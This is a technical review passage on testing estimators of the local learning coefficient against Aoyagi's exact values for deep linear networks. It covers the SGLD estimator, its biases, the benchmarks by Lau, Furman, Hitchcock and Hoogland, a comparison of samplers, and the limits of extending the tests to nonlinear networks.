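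Graziani proves a result that resembles the full-rank column of the table for networks of any depth whose units raise their input to a fixed power. It applies to functions that need the whole architecture. Let D be the number of weights minus the number of independent symmetries of the architecture. If, at every optimum, every weight change other than a symmetry alters the function to first order, then λ is exactly D/2. In the one singular example where Graziani knows all the optima, D is 8 and λ is 4. If only s < D independent changes have a first-order effect at some optimum, the result is only that λ is at most (D+s)/4.

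## The formula as a known answer for testing estimators

Aoyagi's formula gives the exact coefficient λ for deep linear networks with millions of weights, so these are the largest models on which anyone can check an estimate of λ against its true value. The usual estimator, from Lau and colleagues, measures how much the loss rises on average when the weights move randomly a short distance from a minimum w*.

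### The estimator

The method draws random weight settings w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where L_n is the average loss on the n data points. The second term is a Gaussian pull of strength γ that keeps the samples close to w*. The inverse temperature β is 1/log n. An ordinary Bayesian posterior has β = 1, so these samples spread further up the sides of the valley. The estimate is

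λ̂ = nβ × [average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)].

Multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ gives the volume exponent λ. When θ = 1, the volume of settings with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting this volume by exp(−nβε) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights against the loss gradient on a small batch of data and towards w*, then adds Gaussian noise with variance equal to the step size η. A step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

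The pull biases the estimate downwards. If the loss rises as hx²/2 along some direction, that direction should contribute 1/2 to the estimate, but it contributes only nβh/(nβh + γ) of that. The bias is negligible for steep directions and large for nearly flat ones.

### Why the estimator needs a test

Watanabe proved that this kind of estimator is unbiased for large n if the samples are exact and stay inside a suitable bounded region. The practical version meets neither condition. Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that using small batches removes the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. The Gaussian pull also doesn't strictly confine the samples to a bounded region. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the estimate still converges to the local learning coefficient for suitable γ.

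### Random networks with up to 100 million weights

Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes and compared the estimates with Aoyagi's λ. The table lists 545 runs.

| Approximate weights | Layers | Widths | Step size η | Steps | n | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 |
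| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 |

They drew every weight from a standard Gaussian, then reduced each matrix to a random rank with probability 50%. The resulting network defined the true map and also served as w*. In a second version of the test, they trained a network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 50,000 steps and used the minimum it found instead. All runs had γ = 1 and a batch size of 500, and the estimate used only the last 10% of each chain.

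In both versions, the estimates follow the true values for networks with up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues show the relative errors, (λ − λ̂)/λ, only in plots, without averages, so the accuracy is hard to quantify.

If the step size is too small, the chain does not settle and the estimate is too low, and if it is too large, the estimate is too high or the chain diverges. Lau and colleagues tuned the settings once per size class, not once per network, and some chains failed. They report a total of 600 runs, including failures, but do not say how many failed in each class.

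Their tuning guide uses the acceptance probability from an exact sampler, which measures the numerical error of each step, and recommends keeping the average between 0.9 and 0.95. The printed advice to increase the step size when acceptance is too low is backwards, because low acceptance means the steps are already too large. The guide also draws largely on experience with deep linear networks, so the test does not show how well someone could tune the sampler on an unfamiliar model.

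The data were also easier than real data. The targets had no noise, so the loss at w* was exactly zero, and the network could always represent the true map.

The samples also stayed much closer to w* than the pull required. With γ = 1, a weight could drift by about 1 along a flat direction, one that leaves the map unchanged. But only the injected noise moves the weights along these directions, and over T steps it moves each weight by about √(ηT), which is 0.07 in the smallest networks and 0.03 in the largest. The size of the neighbourhood the estimate covered therefore depended more on the length of the chain than on γ.

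### One experiment in two papers

Furman and Lau report the same test, with the same settings and the same number of runs in every class. The two papers share two authors and appear to describe a single experiment, so the second is not a replication.

Furman and Lau also tracked the estimate during training, in networks with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and hidden layers of equal width. When the initial weights are small, such a network learns in jumps that raise the rank of its map. At each checkpoint, they used the network's current map as the true map, which makes the checkpoint an optimum. The estimate rose with each jump.

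The exact coefficient need not rise with rank. If the hidden layers have at least 10 units, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 12.5 for every rank from 0 to 5. The optimal weights then form a single piece of codimension 25, so every local value is also 12.5. In networks this wide, a rising estimate reflects how steep the loss is over the distances the sampler covers, not a change in λ. Here the chains had 100 steps of size 10⁻⁶, enough to move each weight by about 0.01 along a flat direction. Although the estimate is not λ, it can still be a useful signal of what the network has learned.

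### A global formula and a local estimate

Aoyagi's theorem gives the global λ, the smallest local value over all optima, whereas the estimator measures the local value at one optimum. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this difference and expect the local values in deep linear networks to be similar, but say they are not certain.

The global and local values can differ even in a network with widths 2, 2 and 2. If the true map is zero, the global λ is 1.5. But where A_1 = 0 and A_2 is invertible, the loss rises quadratically in all four entries of A_1, so the local value is 2. The recipe of Lau and colleagues, applied to this network, would give a zero map in 11 draws out of 36, and the local value would be 2 in 8 of those 11.

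The gap is smaller when the map has higher rank. Suppose one of two 100 × 100 matrices has rank 50 and the other is invertible. The global λ is 4,687.5 and the local value is 5,000, so an estimator that returned the exact local value would appear to be 6.7% too high. The main plot's logarithmic axes make a gap of this size hard to see. A plot of relative errors would show it, but readers could not tell it apart from sampling error.

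The random weights also make part of the test easy. If no matrix has its rank reduced, the product almost surely has the largest rank that the widths allow. Then λ is r(H_0 + H_N − r)/2, and the part of Aoyagi's formula that comes from singularities is zero. Reducing the ranks makes that part nonzero, but it is often less than half of λ. In the example with width 100, it contributes 937.5 of the total 4,687.5.

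### A benchmark with exact local values

In *From Global to Local*, Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland removed the mismatch by generating two kinds of optima whose local coefficients they could calculate.

At a "special" optimum, the local learning coefficient equals the global λ. The construction of such an optimum starts with matrices that have r ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with r at most half the width. It then applies a random change of basis at every layer, including the input and output, which makes the weights look realistic without changing the local coefficient. The changes of basis are kept mild so that the weights stay numerically stable.

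A "generic" optimum can have a higher local coefficient. Each matrix starts with a random number of ones, at most one per row and column, and then undergoes a random change of basis as before. The method for calculating the local coefficient builds on the work of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi and needs only the ranks of the matrices and of the products of consecutive matrices. These ranks have typical values on each piece of the optimal set. The local coefficient is half the smallest codimension among the pieces whose typical ranks are all at least as large as the ranks at the chosen point.

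In the network with widths 2, 2 and 2, for example, the zero map has three pieces. Their typical ranks for (A_1, A_2) are (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and their codimensions are 4, 4 and 3. At a point with ranks (0, 2), only the piece with the same ranks qualifies. Its codimension is 4, so the local value is 2. At the origin, all three pieces qualify, so the local value is 1.5.

Hitchcock and Hoogland state both underlying theorems for networks with equal widths, so every network in the benchmark has equal widths. The special optima come from networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights. The generic optima come from networks with at most about 10,000 weights, because the number of pieces to check grows too quickly with network size.

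### How five samplers compared

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested plain SGLD and four variants. Two variants adapt the step size for each weight. RMSPropSGLD divides it by the recent size of that weight's gradient, and AdamSGLD also averages the gradient over recent steps. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, give the weights momentum and friction. Each sampler ran for 50,000 steps with n = 10⁶ and γ = 1, on 100 learning problems.

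At special optima, every sampler had an average relative error close to zero at some step size. The two adaptive samplers did so over a wider range of step sizes and with less variation between networks. Plain SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. The adaptive samplers' advantage was clearest at 1 million and 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000. As in the earlier test, the errors appear only in plots.

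Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD over AdamSGLD because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD's loss trace spikes and its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum of half the parameter count by orders of magnitude. AdamSGLD degrades gradually, so a user who doesn't know the true value could miss the problem.

Adaptive step sizes probably work well because the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. A single step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes the sampler slow in the rest. However, the adaptive sampler that Hitchcock and Hoogland tested omits a correction that is strictly required when step sizes change, so it may not sample exactly the intended distribution.

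The ranking was different at generic optima. In the small networks where Hitchcock and Hoogland could test both kinds of optima, SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. Both adaptive samplers overestimated the coefficient at generic optima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate there but too low at special optima. The evidence for RMSPropSGLD therefore comes from special optima in larger networks, and nobody knows whether it would also do best at generic optima in networks of that size.

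### Why the convergence proofs do not apply

Existing proofs that SGLD samples the right distribution generally assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with N matrices, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the gradient can grow as distance to the power 2N − 1. As *From Global to Local* points out, the assumption holds only when N = 1.

A chain can diverge even on a loss of x⁴/4 in one variable. Without noise, a step takes x to x − (ηnβ/2)x³. If |x| is greater than 2/√(ηnβ), the step overshoots zero and lands further out than it started, and the next step overshoots by more. Random noise will eventually push a chain past this point, though that may take far longer than any practical run.

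The benchmark results suggest that samplers often give good local estimates before this happens, but no theorem explains why. Hitchcock and Hoogland think a proof would have to identify the region that a chain effectively explores.

### Tests by other groups

The benchmark is not fully independent of the original test. Hitchcock was a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, Lau's institution, and Hoogland has written papers with all four of Lau's co-authors. No unconnected group appears to have published a repeat of the deep linear test.

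The nearest outside test is much smaller. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, compared several estimators on the losses u² and u²v², which both have λ = 1/2. The second is also the loss of the width-one linear network with two matrices. Cai notes that the practical target for this loss is below 1/2 because the multiplicity is 2. At Cai's settings, an exact calculation of the average rise in loss gives about 0.43.

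This bias is roughly (θ − 1)/log(nβ). It hardly matters in wide networks, where λ is much larger than θ, but it can be serious in a thin, deep network. For the earlier example of 20 matrices and a true map of zero, where λ is 27.5, the estimate at n = 10⁶ would be too low by roughly 9 even with perfect sampling.

Exact values from other work could support further tests. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues offer their exact values for two-parameter models as ground truth for calibrating samplers. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) also gives exact local values and suggests testing the SGLD estimator against them in future work.

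### From linear to nonlinear networks

Success on deep linear networks shows that the estimator can work in models with very many weights and many flat directions. These tests do not cover the more extreme flatness that nonlinear networks can have, such as that of the tanh network described earlier when all its weights are zero, so an estimator could pass them all and still be wrong at such a point.

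Two checks on small ReLU networks give partial support. In a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full data set and corrects its numerical errors. The two agreed for data sets of 100 to 100,000 points, which suggests that small batches added little error. But both methods used the same starting point and the same pull toward it, so they could agree and both be wrong. In the other check, they rescaled adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, in a way that leaves the network's output unchanged. The estimate stayed the same, as the true coefficient does, but only after they adjusted the sampler's step sizes by hand to match the rescaling.

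Furman and Lau wrote in 2024 that testing the accuracy of estimators on nonlinear networks would have to wait for new mathematics. Aoyagi has since supplied exact values of the learning coefficient for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which could serve as a test. The test would have to be precise, because in the earlier example with 200 parameters, λ is 95 and half the parameter count is 100, so an error of 5% would be enough to confuse the two.

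For larger networks, Lau and colleagues relied on comparing estimates with each other. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 data set, changing one training setting at a time while keeping the sampler's settings fixed. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. A bias that varies with the training setting could create or hide such a pattern, though one that affects every estimate equally would not.

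The benchmark offers some support for such comparisons. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD ordered pairs of networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, at least in the larger networks. But the widths in the class with 10 million weights run from 500 to 2,000, so many of the true values are far apart, and ordering two checkpoints of the same network can be much harder.

Comparisons during training have a further problem, because a checkpoint may not be at a minimum. Cai calculates the estimate for a loss with constant gradient g. The samples drift downhill, and the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is negative and therefore impossible for a true learning coefficient.

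Absolute estimates for nonlinear networks need even more caution. Lau and colleagues report estimates of around 1,000 for a ReLU network with 1.9 million weights, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, using γ = 100 and n = 60,000. At those settings, the pull more than halves the contribution of any direction with curvature below about 0.018. The threshold in the larger deep linear runs was about 0.000014. The MNIST estimate may therefore omit many shallow directions that the sampler would have counted at the deep linear settings.
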